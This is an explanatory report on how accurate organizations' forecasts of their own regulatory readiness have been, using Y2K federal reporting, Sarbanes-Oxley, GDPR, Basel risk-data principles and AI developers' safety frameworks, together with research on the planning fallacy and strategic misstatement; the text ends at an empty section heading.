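# How accurate are organizations' forecasts of their own compliance and governance readiness?

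## What is a readiness forecast, and how can it be scored?

A readiness forecast is an organization's statement of when it will meet a requirement or what meeting it will cost. Governments and regulators usually give organizations months or years to meet a new requirement, and organizations report on their progress in the meantime. For example, a bank might assure its supervisor that a new data system will be running by the end of next year, or a government department might estimate the cost of repairing its computers.

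Regulators use these statements to decide where to send inspectors, and investors use them to judge how much expense and legal risk lies ahead. Members of the public may rely on them when they trust an organization with their money or personal data. All of them need to know how much to believe an organization that says it will be ready by a certain date. Past deadlines offer some evidence, because auditors, supervisors and survey researchers later checked who had complied. Usable records exist for four cases: the repair of US government computers before the year 2000, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the Basel rules on banks' risk data. More recently, AI developers have set dates for their own safety measures.

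### The requirements and their deadlines

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. In 1997 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies' spending, began requiring agencies to report quarterly on their repairs to "mission-critical" systems, those on which an agency's main work depended. OMB first wanted every repaired system in use by November 1999, then moved the target up to March 1999.

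Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after large accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, implemented section 404 of the act with *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2003). Under this rule, a public company's annual report must include management's assessment of its internal control over financial reporting, meaning the checks that keep errors and fraud out of the accounts, and an outside auditor's attestation. Larger companies, those above roughly $75 million in market value according to Law Journal Newsletters (2004), first had to comply for fiscal years ending on or after 15 June 2004, but the SEC later moved that date to 15 November 2004.

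The European Union adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and applied it from 25 May 2018. It covers organizations established in the EU that process personal data, and organizations elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. They must handle the data lawfully and be able to show that they do, or face fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

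In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks could not quickly add up what they stood to lose across all their divisions. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013) set out eleven principles for banks to fix this. The principles applied first to global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), the roughly 30 banks under the strictest international rules. Banks designated as G-SIBs in 2011 or 2012 had until January 2016 to comply, and those designated later had three years from their designation.

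A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on testing its most capable models for severe risks, such as help with making biological weapons, and acting on the results. According to the UK government, 16 companies signed voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) includes a promise to publish such a framework by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to publish one.

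### Statements about now, about a date and about money

People often confuse three kinds of statements that need different checks. In a self-assessment, an organization reports how far it meets a requirement now. In a date forecast, it predicts when it will finish, and in a cost forecast, it predicts how much finishing will cost. OMB's summary of the agencies' reports for November 1997 contains all three. Agencies counted 27 percent of their 8,589 mission-critical systems as already compliant, gave dates for finishing each phase of the work, and expected to spend $3.9 billion.

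An outsider with access and expertise, such as an auditor, supervisor, inspector or independent researcher, can check a self-assessment on the day the organization makes it by making an outside assessment of the same thing. The usual obstacle is access. Joel Willemssen led reviews of civil agencies' computer systems at the General Accounting Office, the audit arm of Congress. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, Willemssen (1999) told Congress about an official who said that 70 percent of data exchanges between federal and state computers were compliant. The official would not provide documents to support the figure, and the auditors could not verify it.

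A date forecast can be scored only once the date arrives, though a missed milestone may show sooner that it was wrong. A cost forecast can be scored only once the money is spent, and only against a total that covers the same items. OMB's $3.9 billion year 2000 estimate excluded replacements that agencies would have bought anyway and the federal share of the states' repair costs. Route Fifty's *OMB pushes year 2000 cost estimate up by $785 million* (1998) reports that the estimate rose to $4.7 billion one quarter later, because several agencies expected to spend more on repairing code than they had previously reported. That increase of a fifth is the difference between two forecasts, so it doesn't show how far either was from the final cost.

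Forecasts of a completion date are often wrong because the organization misjudges its current state. Suppose a firm has 100 systems to repair, believes that 60 are done, and repairs five a month, so it forecasts that it will finish in eight months. An inspector then finds that ten of the 60 do not work and that the firm's inventory missed another 20 that need repair. The firm has 70 systems left, which will take 14 months at the same pace. It will finish six months late even though it estimated its pace correctly.

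Something close to this happened at the US Department of Transportation in the autumn of 1997. The department's Federal Aviation Administration had finished assessing only 38 percent of its systems when it identified another 245 as mission-critical. Two years before the end of 1999, OMB could already conclude that the department was unlikely to meet its milestones and had probably underestimated its costs, since it did not yet know what it had to fix. Organizations can also misjudge their speed, for example through the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take even when one knows that similar past tasks ran late. This error is harder for an outsider to spot early because there is no list of systems to inspect.

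### Hit rate and slip ratio

Two measures cover most of what matters in scoring a date forecast. The hit rate is the share of organizations forecasting compliance by a given date that had complied by then. The slip ratio is the actual time taken divided by the time forecast.

Suppose 150 of 200 surveyed firms expect to comply by the deadline, and 90 of those 150 do. The hit rate is then 90/150, or 60 percent. It excludes the 50 firms that did not expect to comply. If 20 of those firms comply anyway, the overall compliance rate is 110/200, or 55 percent.

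Published surveys often give only the totals, here 75 percent of 200 firms expecting to comply before the deadline and 55 percent complying after it. Those totals show only that the hit rate is between 40 and 73 percent. If all 110 compliant firms had forecast compliance, the hit rate would be 110/150, or 73 percent. If all 50 firms that didn't expect to comply had done so, only 60 of the 150 that did expect to could have complied, and the hit rate would be 40 percent. Finding the actual figure requires going back to the same firms and matching each answer to its outcome.

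A 12-month plan that takes 18 months has a slip ratio of 1.5, meaning it took 50% longer than planned. The firm with the faulty inventory has a ratio of 14/8, or 1.75. A ratio below 1 means the organization finished early.

The slip ratio depends heavily on when the organization made the forecast. If a firm says ten months into a 12-month plan that it has two months to go, and then needs eight, its slip ratio is 4 measured from that forecast and 1.5 measured from the original plan. Both ratios are correct, but scorers should not average them or compare one firm's first forecast with another's last. A 12-month plan still incomplete after 24 months has a slip ratio of at least 2, and leaving it out because it has no end date yet will make the group's forecasts look more accurate than they were.

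The hit rate and the slip ratio can also give different results for the same group of firms. The hit rate counts a firm that finishes a day late the same as one that finishes three years late. If most firms miss their dates by a week, the hit rate will be low but the slip ratio will be close to 1, and for many purposes an investor or regulator would be right to trust those firms.

### What gets in the way of a fair score

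Both measures assume that someone can tell whether an organization has complied. Sarbanes-Oxley comes closest to a clear test, because management must assess whether controls were effective on the last day of the fiscal year and an auditor must attest to that assessment. The GDPR requires "appropriate technical and organisational measures", which depend on the state of the art, the cost, and the risk to the people concerned, so a firm and its regulator could disagree in good faith about what is appropriate. Elizabeth Denham, then the UK's Information Commissioner, warned that "GDPR preparation doesn't end on 25 May 2018", as quoted by Think Digital Partners (2018). On that view, a firm could be compliant on that day and out of compliance by the autumn. UKAuthority's *Elizabeth Denham attempts to allay fears over a hard deadline* reported that there would be no grace period, since organizations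 had already had two years to prepare, but that the regulator would take into account whether a firm had reported its own problems and could show who was responsible for what. The Basel principles also leave room for judgment, since banks may leave out data that would not change a decision and, in exceptional circumstances, may trade one principle off against another.

With AI developers, the score depends on what the scorer requires of the document. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with a published framework. Nine of the frameworks contain capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards, and eight contain conditions for halting development. Scoring on publication alone gives a count of twelve, which falls to nine if capability thresholds are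 also required, although the Seoul text lets companies define their thresholds in other ways.

Organizations can also change what they count. OMB let each agency decide which of its systems were mission-critical, and the Social Security Administration switched from counting modules to counting whole systems between one quarterly report and the next. The government-wide total fell from 8,589 in November 1997 to "more than 6,000" in OMB's *11th Quarterly Report*, from the end of 1999. The 2,296 systems that were compliant in November 1997 make up 27 percent of 8,589, but they would make up 38 percent of 6,000 if every system dropped from the count had been non-compliant. Redefinition means reaching a goal by narrowing its scope, rewording it or changing what counts as done, and an outsider who sees only the percentage cannot detect it. Some changes make an organization look less ready, and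 some agencies lowered their figures in 1997 because they had adopted a stricter definition of compliance.

An organization can also pass the test without achieving its purpose. People who depended on Medicare payments, for example, cared whether the service kept running. Willemssen pointed out that making each system compliant does not guarantee this, because the systems also have to exchange data with one another and with outside partners.

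Deadlines can move earlier or later after a forecast is made. Route Fifty's *OMB moves up 2000 deadline* (1998) reported a change that took eight months off the agencies' schedule. An agency that had planned for November 1999 and finished in August would have beaten its own forecast but missed the government's target. The SEC's *Management's Report on Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2004) gave larger companies five more months, after five companies had written to argue that auditors could not prepare for a standard that was not yet final. Companies whose fiscal year ended on 30 June gained a full year, because their 2004 year-end now fell before the start date, while those with a December year-end gained nothing. It is probably fairest to score each forecast against the date the forecaster had in mind and to record the change of deadline separately.

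Surveys bring two further problems. The firms that answer before a deadline are often not the firms that answer after it. If the first survey reaches mostly large companies with legal departments and the second reaches everyone, compliance will seem to fall short of the forecasts even if every forecast came true. Firms that are behind may also prefer not to answer. The year 2000 reports on state-run programs show how much missing answers can affect the results. In early 1999 the federal government had a readiness date or a claim of compliance from all 50 state-level organizations running Food Stamps, but for the systems that check who is eligible for Medicaid, the health program for people on low incomes, it had no report from 33 of 51. Of the 18 that did report, 3 were compliant, or 17 percent. The rate for all 51 would be 6 percent if none of the other 33 were ready and 71 percent if all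 of them were. Some of the 33 may have just been slow with the paperwork. The reports that did arrive came largely from the states themselves, and reviewers who made site visits occasionally found them too optimistic.

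## Why would an organization misjudge its own timetable?

The states' over-optimistic reports on their year 2000 readiness could have come about in three ways. Officials may have sincerely believed in a schedule that was too short (the planning fallacy). They may have doubted the date but reported it anyway because a favorable date benefited them (strategic misstatement). Or they may not yet have found all the work. An outsider sees the same date in each case, but the best response depends on the cause. It makes sense to add time if officials were too hopeful, to ask who benefits if they misstated the date, and to ask for the inventory if they are still finding work.

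### The planning fallacy

In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished two kinds of information used in forecasting. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as the steps in the plan and the skills of the team. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out. They argued that people rely on singular information even when they have plenty of distributional information, and so underestimate how long their plans will take. Later writers call reliance on singular information the inside view and reliance on distributional information the outside view.

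A building, for example, opens on time only if no supplier is late, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. If a project faces ten independent threats like these, each with a 5 percent chance of happening, a planner can reasonably dismiss any one of them, yet the chance that at least one happens is about 40 percent. Planners who add a margin for delay usually add too little, because they start from the original date and don't move far enough from it.

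*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) retells Kahneman's story about his time on a team planning a school curriculum. Someone asked the team's expert how long comparable teams had taken. The expert replied, with some discomfort, that some had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The expert had known this all along but hadn't mentioned it until asked.

The best-known experiments are in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (Buehler, Griffin and Ross, 1994). In one, 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo in Canada, all in the last semester of their honours thesis, gave a best estimate of when they would submit it, along with best-case and worst-case dates. The course coordinator recorded when each thesis arrived. The students' best estimates averaged 33.9 days, but they took an average of 55.5, a slip ratio of about 1.6. Only 30 percent finished by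 their best estimate, and fewer than half by their worst-case date. The averages leave out four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later, so the true slip was larger.

In this study, many students finished within five or ten days of their forecast date, almost none finished much earlier, and others finished far later. The forecasts were still informative, since students who gave later dates tended to finish later (the correlation was 0.77). A regulator deciding which banks to inspect first might therefore learn something from their forecast dates, even if nearly all the dates are too early.

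In a second study, Buehler and colleagues asked 104 students to name tasks they meant to finish in the coming week. For 62 of them, the academic task had an outside deadline, on average 12.9 days away. These students expected to finish in 5.9 days but took 11.0. While 81 percent met the deadline, only 39 percent met their own prediction. An organization facing a new rule may likewise promise only to meet the legal deadline, or it may promise to finish months earlier. The student results suggest that the first promise is much more likely to be kept, though a student assignment is a far smaller task than rebuilding a bank's data systems.

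To see how people arrive at such dates, the researchers had other students think aloud while predicting. About 71 percent of their thoughts described the work going to plan, 7 percent concerned past experience, and 3 percent concerned possible problems. In a further experiment, 123 students predicted when they would finish a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they did. Among those who received no special instructions, 29 percent finished by their predicted time. The figure was 38 percent among students who first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, which was not a significant improvement. It rose to 60 percent only among students who also wrote a scenario in which they finished this assignment at their usual time. Even in that group the average error was no smaller, and students were as likely to guess too late as too early.

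Remembering past lateness helps little when people blame it on one-off causes. When Buehler and colleagues asked students to explain a project that had run late, the students gave more temporary and more specific reasons for their own delays than for a friend's. Someone who blames a broken printer for the last delay has no reason to expect the next project to be late.

*Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (2018) points out that the inside-outside account assumes people have a record of similar tasks but ignore it. A company facing a wholly new kind of rule may have no such record, and then its error is not a planning fallacy in the strict sense. But most companies have run large computer projects before, and few could claim not to know how those went.

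### Forecasts that pay

Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, argued that cost underestimates were strategic misstatements. They compared the estimated and actual construction costs of 258 railways, roads, bridges and tunnels worth $90 billion. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects. The average overrun was 28 percent overall, 45 percent for rail and 20 percent for roads. The study covered costs, not dates, but its reasoning about motives applies to both.

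Flyvbjerg and colleagues attributed low estimates to incentives, because low estimates get projects approved and forecasters are rarely penalized for being wrong. They reached this explanation by ruling out others. If poor data were the cause, forecasters should overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and their forecasts should improve as methods improve. Instead, underestimates were more common, and overruns showed no trend over 70 years. They also rejected plain optimism, since a whole profession would hardly go on making the same mistake for decades. As support, they cited interviews by the planning scholar Martin Wachs, in which planners, engineers and economists admitted that they had had to "cook" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. They also speculated that road estimates were better because US state road departments often receive money by formula and so have less to gain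 from a low figure.

They conceded that this was not final proof of lying. The step about learning is probably the weakest. The students who couldn't use their own past lateness had nothing obvious to gain from a false date, and Kahneman and Tversky reported that the planning fallacy often occurs even when underestimating is penalized. So a bias can persist without anyone lying.

Project promoters objected that Flyvbjerg and colleagues measured overruns from the estimate at the time of the decision to build, when designs are still vague, and that projects change afterwards. For example, planners of the Los Angeles Blue Line added safer crossings, fences and better sidewalks, so the finished railway was better than the one in the estimate. The reply was that decision-makers can only use the estimate they have, and that promoters often leave out safety and environmental costs until the project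 is too far along to stop. Both points can be right, since some additions are improvements and others were foreseeable from the start.

A subtler objection is that choosing projects by their estimates can make unbiased forecasts look optimistic. Antler and Bachi (2024), in *Naive Calibration*, model a firm that funds only projects with promising estimates. In their example, with numbers added here, projects cost 40 and return anything from 0 to 100 with equal probability. Half the estimates are exactly right and the other half are random numbers between 0 and 100, so the estimates are correct on average across all projects. The firm funds every project with an estimate above 40. Among those, the average estimate is 70 but the average return is only 60, because some of the high estimates were random. Data from finished projects alone would therefore show a bias of 10, even though the forecasts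 were unbiased overall. The same would happen with costs or completion times.

This kind of selection could inflate the overruns in any study of projects that someone chose to build. It should matter less for compulsory rules, since few companies can ignore a law because the estimate looks bad. It may still matter when a company hires the cheapest contractor or chooses which voluntary promises to make.

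Researchers on software projects are more cautious than Flyvbjerg about how common deception is. In *Time Predictions* (2018), Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a small survey in which 66 percent of information technology professionals said they had lied about cost or time predictions. Another small study found that staff seldom distorted their estimates, but that managers often demanded lower figures without explaining how to save the time. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen conclude that deception certainly happens, and happens more when the forecaster wants a project approved, but that nobody has shown it is the main cause of late projects. Flyvbjerg has also softened his position a little. In *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022), he attributes the bias in big, strategic projects mainly to politics but expects honest error as well.

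A company can have reason to misstate its compliance forecast in either direction. An early date and a low cost can help it reassure investors or avoid an inspection, while a late date and a high cost can help it persuade the government to postpone or weaken a rule. The same company could give both forecasts to different audiences in the same month.

### Work that nobody had counted

Organizations often learn how much work a rule requires only after they start on it, as the Federal Aviation Administration did with its year 2000 repairs. This can make a forecast too short even when nobody is optimistic or dishonest.

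Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report a study in which 35 software companies estimated the time and cost of the same project. The 17 that had taken part in a preliminary study of the client's needs bid on average 70 percent more than the others. Companies with experience of similar projects also bid about 60 percent more than those without. Bids are prices, so they partly reflect how much a company wants the job. But the gap is large, and it suggests that learning more about a task mostly makes companies aware of more work to do.

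*In-class Data Analysis Replications* (2023) gives a smaller example, in which students repeated the data analysis of published studies. Before starting, they expected to need a median of 5 hours, but they took 8. They overestimated the time for preparing the data and underestimated the time for running the analysis and interpreting it. Although the work was easier than they had expected, it took longer because they kept having to redo the analysis, and it is hard to predict how many rounds a task will take before doing it.

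Scope discovery could partly explain the one-sided errors that Flyvbjerg and colleagues found. An inventory is more likely to miss systems than to list ones that don't exist, so discoveries tend to lengthen the work. Flyvbjerg and colleagues answered that planners can't know which problem will turn up, but can know from other projects that some problem will, and can budget for it. This seems right, and it means there is no sharp line between the three explanations. A team that misses hidden work on its first big project is ignorant of the scope. A team that has had such surprises on five earlier projects and still leaves no room for them is committing the planning fallacy. A team that has an allowance but removes it because the total would upset the board is misstating its forecast.

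### From one person to an organization

Organizations rarely let one person set a date, and experiments mostly suggest that groups do not catch their members' errors. *The planning fallacy and group predictions*, a master's thesis (Messervey, 2002), reports studies in which people predicted how long a joint task would take after either a discussion or silent thought. In the first study, participants overestimated the time they would need for a laboratory puzzle, perhaps because they had never done it before. In the next two, they had an incentive to finish a puzzle quickly or to complete a take-home assignment. Participants in both studies underestimated the time, and those who had talked it over were more optimistic.

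*Collaborative planning and prediction* (Buehler, Messervey and Griffin, 2005) reports three studies of individual and group forecasts, with tasks from short laboratory exercises to extensive real projects. Individuals were too optimistic, and groups that discussed the forecast were more so. Discussion focused people on the things that would help them succeed, which accounted for the extra optimism. According to the British Psychological Society's summary, the researchers suggested that combining individual predictions might work better. The participants were not compliance departments, though, and discussion may not have the same effect when it includes an auditor or someone who ran the last late project.

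People also change forecasts to suit their superiors. Wachs's planners adjusted figures for the officials above them, and Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite a study in which software managers deliberately gave low time predictions to make projects look attractive to top management. They also describe a transport planner who knew that a budget was too low and found it difficult to tell the politicians. Small changes at each level can add up. Suppose a team expects to need 14 months, and each of three managers above it takes off a month, confident that the team can work a little harder. The board hears 11 months, and if the team was right, the slip ratio will be 1.27. Interviews and surveys like the ones cited here show that people soften bad news for their superiors, but they don't measure how much a date typically changes at each level.

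Managers may set overly optimistic timetables without being dishonest. In one experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people who had just written about a time they had power over someone predicted that they would finish a formatting task sooner than people who had written about lacking power. If the effect holds outside the laboratory, the people with the authority to set a date are also the most inclined to set it early.

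### How common is the optimism?

Forecasts are not always too short, although the experiments on theses and the stories about opera houses may give that impression. In *From Origami to Software Development*, a review, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2012) found that studies in engineering and management reported underestimates more often than overestimates, but studies in psychology did not. Their later book reports an average error of 20 to 30 percent, with no general bias in either direction. Predictions for small software tasks were unbiased or too long, while projects of at least 100 hours of work had a median overrun of about 20 percent.

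These figures are for hours of work, but a readiness forecast is usually a date. A team can estimate its hours perfectly and still finish months late because other work came first. A large compliance programme will therefore probably run more than 20 percent late.

Part of the contrast between small and large tasks may be an artifact of sorting tasks by how long they actually took. Suppose ten people do the same job and each predicts ten hours. A researcher who sorts this way will count the unlucky ones, who take 14 hours, as underestimating a large task, and the lucky ones, who take seven, as overestimating a small one. Roy (2014), in *Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism*, argues more broadly that many apparently optimistic errors come from features of the task, not from wishful thinking.

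Averages can also mislead because there is a limit to how early a project can finish but not to how late. If five projects forecast at ten months take 9, 9, 10, 10 and 32 months, the average is 14 months, or 40 percent over, although four of the five were on time or early. This skew can't explain everything, because if forecasters were giving dates or costs they had an even chance of beating, about half of projects would overrun, not the 86 percent that Flyvbjerg and colleagues counted. But it is a good reason to ask for the median and the share of projects that met their forecasts along with any average slip.

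### Telling the explanations apart

Any of these causes could produce the same delay, so the useful evidence is how forecasts change with time, audience and incentives. The table shows the pattern expected if each cause acted alone.

| What to look at | Planning fallacy | Strategic misstatement | Scope discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts as the deadline nears | Remain somewhat too early | Stay good until approval is won or the delay is obvious, then jump | Move later with each inventory, then settle |
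| Anonymous answers | Like public ones | Gloomier than public ones | Like public ones |
| After repeated misses | Errors persist, each with its own excuse | Errors persist while optimism pays | Errors shrink on familiar work |
| A penalty for missing the date | Little change | Forecasts turn cautious | Little change |
| Forecast by a colleague outside the team | Later than the team's | Close to the team's private view | No better than the team's |

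Evidence on how the timing of a forecast affects its accuracy is suggestive but inconclusive. Buehler and colleagues' thesis students were in their final semester and still misjudged their finish dates by three weeks, so being near the end does not eliminate the planning fallacy. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that 31 large road projects in Norway had no average overrun against the budgets set when construction began, but cost 53 percent more than the earlier estimates parliament saw when it decided to build. Promoters lowballing the early figure could explain the gap, but so could ground surveys that engineers made between the two estimates. Telling which would require the internal estimates from before the vote.

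Buehler and colleagues told some students that the study was meant to check their predictions and told others only that it was about student activities. Both groups were equally optimistic, and on average they were about 70 to 74 percent sure of meeting their dates. That counts against the idea that they were only trying to look good. However, a comment on the forum LessWrong's page about the *planning fallacy* quotes a Wikipedia summary of an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimistic bias. A thirdhand summary deserves little weight, but the test is easy to run on organizations. A survey firm could ask compliance staff in confidence when they expect to finish and compare their answers with what their employers have told investors.

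People seem to learn little from repeated misses. In *"I'll Finish It This Week" And Other Lies* (2021), four researchers tracked their own weekly plans for nine months and finished 47 percent of tasks on time in the first three months, 59 percent in the next three and 51 percent in the last. Four people are too few to prove anything, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite independent evaluations of a well-known training course for programmers that gives feedback on predicted and actual times, and these also found no gain in accuracy. In a study of software developers, past overoptimism was the best available predictor of future overoptimism, though far from a reliable one. This persistence makes it less likely that forecasts miss only because people discover more work than they expected, at least for familiar work, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts were hopeful or misstated. Readiness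 forecasts can be checked for the same pattern by comparing quarterly reports about the same date. If an organization postpones its date by three months every quarter, outsiders no longer have reason to attribute the delays to surprises.

Penalties and rewards can change a forecast without making it more accurate. Restaurant staff, who face angry customers if a table isn't ready, tend to exaggerate how long the wait will be. In an experiment that paid people for accurate predictions, people predicted longer times but were no more accurate. Software companies that held staff accountable for their estimates got more accurate ones, but Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen warn that this may be because developers cut the work to fit the prediction. An organization that starts hitting its dates once a fine or a bonus is at stake may therefore only have narrowed what it counts as done.

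## Did US government agencies know how ready they were for the year 2000?

The repair of federal computers before 2000 is a good test of whether organizations meet deadlines by narrowing what they count. For almost three years, agencies reported the same percentage measure to OMB every quarter, and auditors examined part of the work behind it.

In 2000, a pension program that stored years as two digits would calculate the age of someone born in 1935 as 00 minus 35, and get minus 35 instead of 65. Some programs would stop at such a result, and others would keep running with wrong figures. Agencies could repair a faulty system, replace it or retire it. OMB divided the work into five phases: awareness of the problem, assessment (finding the systems with the fault), renovation (changing their code or data), validation (testing the changes) and implementation (putting the tested system back into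 daily use). OMB's *5th Quarterly Report* (1998) defined a system as compliant if it would process data accurately through the century change.

The headline percentage covered only mission-critical systems, and agencies applied that label very differently. According to Government Executive (1998), a magazine for federal managers, auditors at the Department of Defense found that six parts of the department had labeled every system mission-critical. Three others said that less than 10 percent of their systems had to be fixed by 2000.

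### What the agencies reported

No agency admitted to being behind schedule in the first round of reports in May 1997, according to Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997). Agencies counted 21 percent of their mission-critical systems as ready. That share fell to 19 percent in August, then rose to 27 percent in November, 35 percent in February 1998 and 40 percent in May. It had reached 92 percent by the end of March 1999, OMB's target date for finishing every system. Eleven of the 24 largest agencies had missed the target, Willemssen told Congress that April. The share was 93 percent in mid-May. OMB counted 6,167 of 6,175 systems as compliant in its last report before the new year, on 14 December 1999.

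In May 1998, seven departments told OMB that they had systems that were behind schedule or would miss the March 1999 target. The other 17 large agencies gave no such warning, and 12 of them met the target, a rough hit rate of 71 percent. Commerce, Energy, Justice, NASA and the Agency for International Development missed it. Of the seven that gave a warning, only Interior finished on time. This measure is harsh, because an agency with a single unfinished system counts as a miss. The result also depends on the target date. When agencies first reported in 1997, the target was November 1999, and 22 of the 24 had finished by mid-December 1999, so their confidence was nearly justified on the original timetable.

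The Defense Department, which had more than a third of the government's mission-critical systems, did worse even over short periods. In August 1998 it expected 69 systems to miss the March 1999 target, up from 34 in May, and officials attributed part of the rise to a new "candor and openness", according to Nextgov's *DOD reports more systems need Y2K fix* (1998). On 2 March 1999 John Hamre, the deputy secretary, forecast that 93 percent of the department's systems would be compliant by the end of the month, as Garamone reported in *1999 is "Year of Testing" Y2K Solutions, Hamre Says* (1999). The department reported 88 percent in May and 89 percent in August, according to Government Executive's *Horn* (1999). Twelve percent of the 2,387 mission-critical systems it had listed in February would be about 290, roughly four times the 69 it had expected to be late.

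### What auditors found behind the percentages

Early on, some agencies called systems compliant on very little evidence. In June 1998 the Defense Department's inspector general, its internal auditor, reported that only an estimated 109 of the 430 systems the department had counted as compliant in November 1997 had the required certification, according to Nextgov's *GAO*. The other 321 may still have worked. Some of the 109 may also have been certified without being tested. George Ullrich, the acting director of a Defense weapons agency, told the inspector general that the first version of the department's plan had not required testing and that staff could certify their own systems with a checklist, as Route Fifty's *IG* (1999) reported.

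The Department of Agriculture mistakenly reported 15 systems as compliant when staff were still developing them or had only planned them.

In November 1998, the Department of Commerce reported that 80 percent of its critical systems were compliant. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Department Is Working to Improve Accuracy of Reporting Y2K Compliance Status* (1999) examined 14 systems from an earlier list of compliant systems. Inspectors could not confirm that three of them were compliant, mainly because staff had not tested them thoroughly for dates after 1999. Five of the 14 were not critical, and the department could produce very little evidence of testing for eight. Ten of the 11 compliant systems had needed little or no work. One repair consisted of widening the year on a printed report to four digits. The list also omitted some critical systems for the 2000 census.

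Fourteen hand-picked systems can't give an error rate for a department. The inspectors looked for important systems with serious date problems, which probably made failures more likely than in a random sample. Of the three systems they couldn't confirm, two used dates so rarely that the risk was low. But the sample supports their main worry that a department could report 80 percent while most of its difficult repairs lay ahead.

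The most serious overstatement concerned Medicare, the public health insurance program for older people. The Health Care Financing Administration, which ran it, relied on outside contractors' systems to process claims. It counted 54 of 78 such systems as compliant at the end of 1998. An independent contractor found important problems or exceptions with all 54, and Willemssen told Congress that none was ready. The General Accounting Office (GAO) described the reported progress as "considerably overstated". More than a year earlier, OMB had noted that some of these contractors had given unrealistic schedules.

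Independent reviews also led agencies to reclassify systems as noncompliant. Commerce reclassified one in February 1999, after a reviewing contractor raised concerns about the system's commercial software and asked for more test data. In November 1998 the Department of Health and Human Services withdrew the compliant status of four Indian Health Service systems because their data exchanges did not comply. The Environmental Protection Agency repaired a date error its reviewers had found, and in early 1999 it still had 57 supposedly compliant systems under review.

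These corrections would have changed the government-wide figure only modestly. Removing all 321 uncertified Defense systems from the November 1997 count would have lowered it from 27 to 23 percent, and the 54 Medicare systems made up less than 1 percent of the government's list in 1999. But millions of people depended on those 54 systems, and the percentage counted each one the same as a system that prints reports. An outsider who wanted to know whether Medicare would pay its bills needed the auditors' account of that program.

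Reporting did improve. The DoD Inspector General's *Guidance for the DoD Year 2000 Quarterly Report* (1999) describes two reviews of audit findings. In the first, 79 of 142 audits and other documents from August 1997 to December 1998 (56 percent) discussed reporting problems. In the second, 10 of 43 from October 1998 to February 1999 (23 percent) did. The auditors still found 40 discrepancies between the department's February 1999 report and what its components had submitted, but 36 were errors staff made while compiling the figures by hand. The auditors judged the errors too few and too small to distort the overall picture. They only compared documents, so they couldn't tell whether the systems worked. Some organizations reported well throughout. GAO found, for example, that the Federal Reserve had effective controls to keep its progress reports accurate.

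### Why the outsiders' projections were too gloomy

Willemssen told Congress in June 1998 that many systems would miss the March 1999 target at the current pace, and that agencies would have to work four times as fast to finish in time. The reported share had risen by 13 percentage points in the six months to May 1998. The table compares the shares agencies later reported with a straight-line projection at that pace.

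| Date | Reported compliant | At the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| August 1998 | 50% | 47% |
| November 1998 | 61% | 53% |
| February 1999 | 79% | 60% |
| End of March 1999 | 92% | 63% |
| Mid-May 1999 | 93% | 66% |

Officials at many agencies had argued that the share of compliant systems would jump once renovation ended on those still counted as noncompliant. They were right about the reported figures. A system counted as compliant only at the end of its repair, so months of work could pass without changing the percentage. In May 1998, agencies had renovated 55 percent of the systems they were repairing but had put only 27 percent back into use. By the autumn they had renovated 90 percent, tested 60 percent and put 52 percent into use, according to Route Fifty's *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (1998).

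Members of Congress made bolder forecasts than Willemssen. Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican, chaired a House subcommittee that graded agencies on their repairs. Route Fifty's *DOD is behind schedule in key date code size-up* (1998) reported that the subcommittee's staff calculated from Defense's progress in late 1997 that the department would finish in 2012. Defense's chief information officer called the analysis wrong, and by December 1999 the department had six mission-critical systems left to repair. Horn estimated in November 1998 that nearly a third of the government's systems would miss the March target (Government Executive, 1998), but only 8 percent did.

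Horn's subcommittee was better at identifying which agencies would be late than at predicting how late they would be. In March 1998 it projected that nine agencies would finish all their systems by the deadline and 15 would not. If the deadline was OMB's March 1999 target, the subcommittee was right about 16 of the 24 agencies. The agencies' own warnings two months later were right about 18. Some of the subcommittee's projections for individual agencies were far off. It expected the Department of Labor to finish 26 percent of its systems, but the department finished them all.

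Counting all of these projections as failed forecasts would be unfair. Willemssen's was conditional and was meant to make agencies work faster. Two months later, the Secretary of Defense told the department's leaders to treat the problem as a major threat to military readiness, an order the department later called a turning point. In October 1998, Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funds. The gloomy projections may have proved wrong partly because they helped bring about these changes.

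The share of systems reported as compliant rose 13 percentage points in the seven weeks before the March target and only one point in the next six weeks. Agencies may have hurried to meet the target and left the hardest systems until last. They may also have been generous about what they called finished when the date arrived. The quarterly figures fit both explanations, and outside reviewers had not yet checked all the systems that agencies counted as compliant.

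### A shorter list and a larger bill

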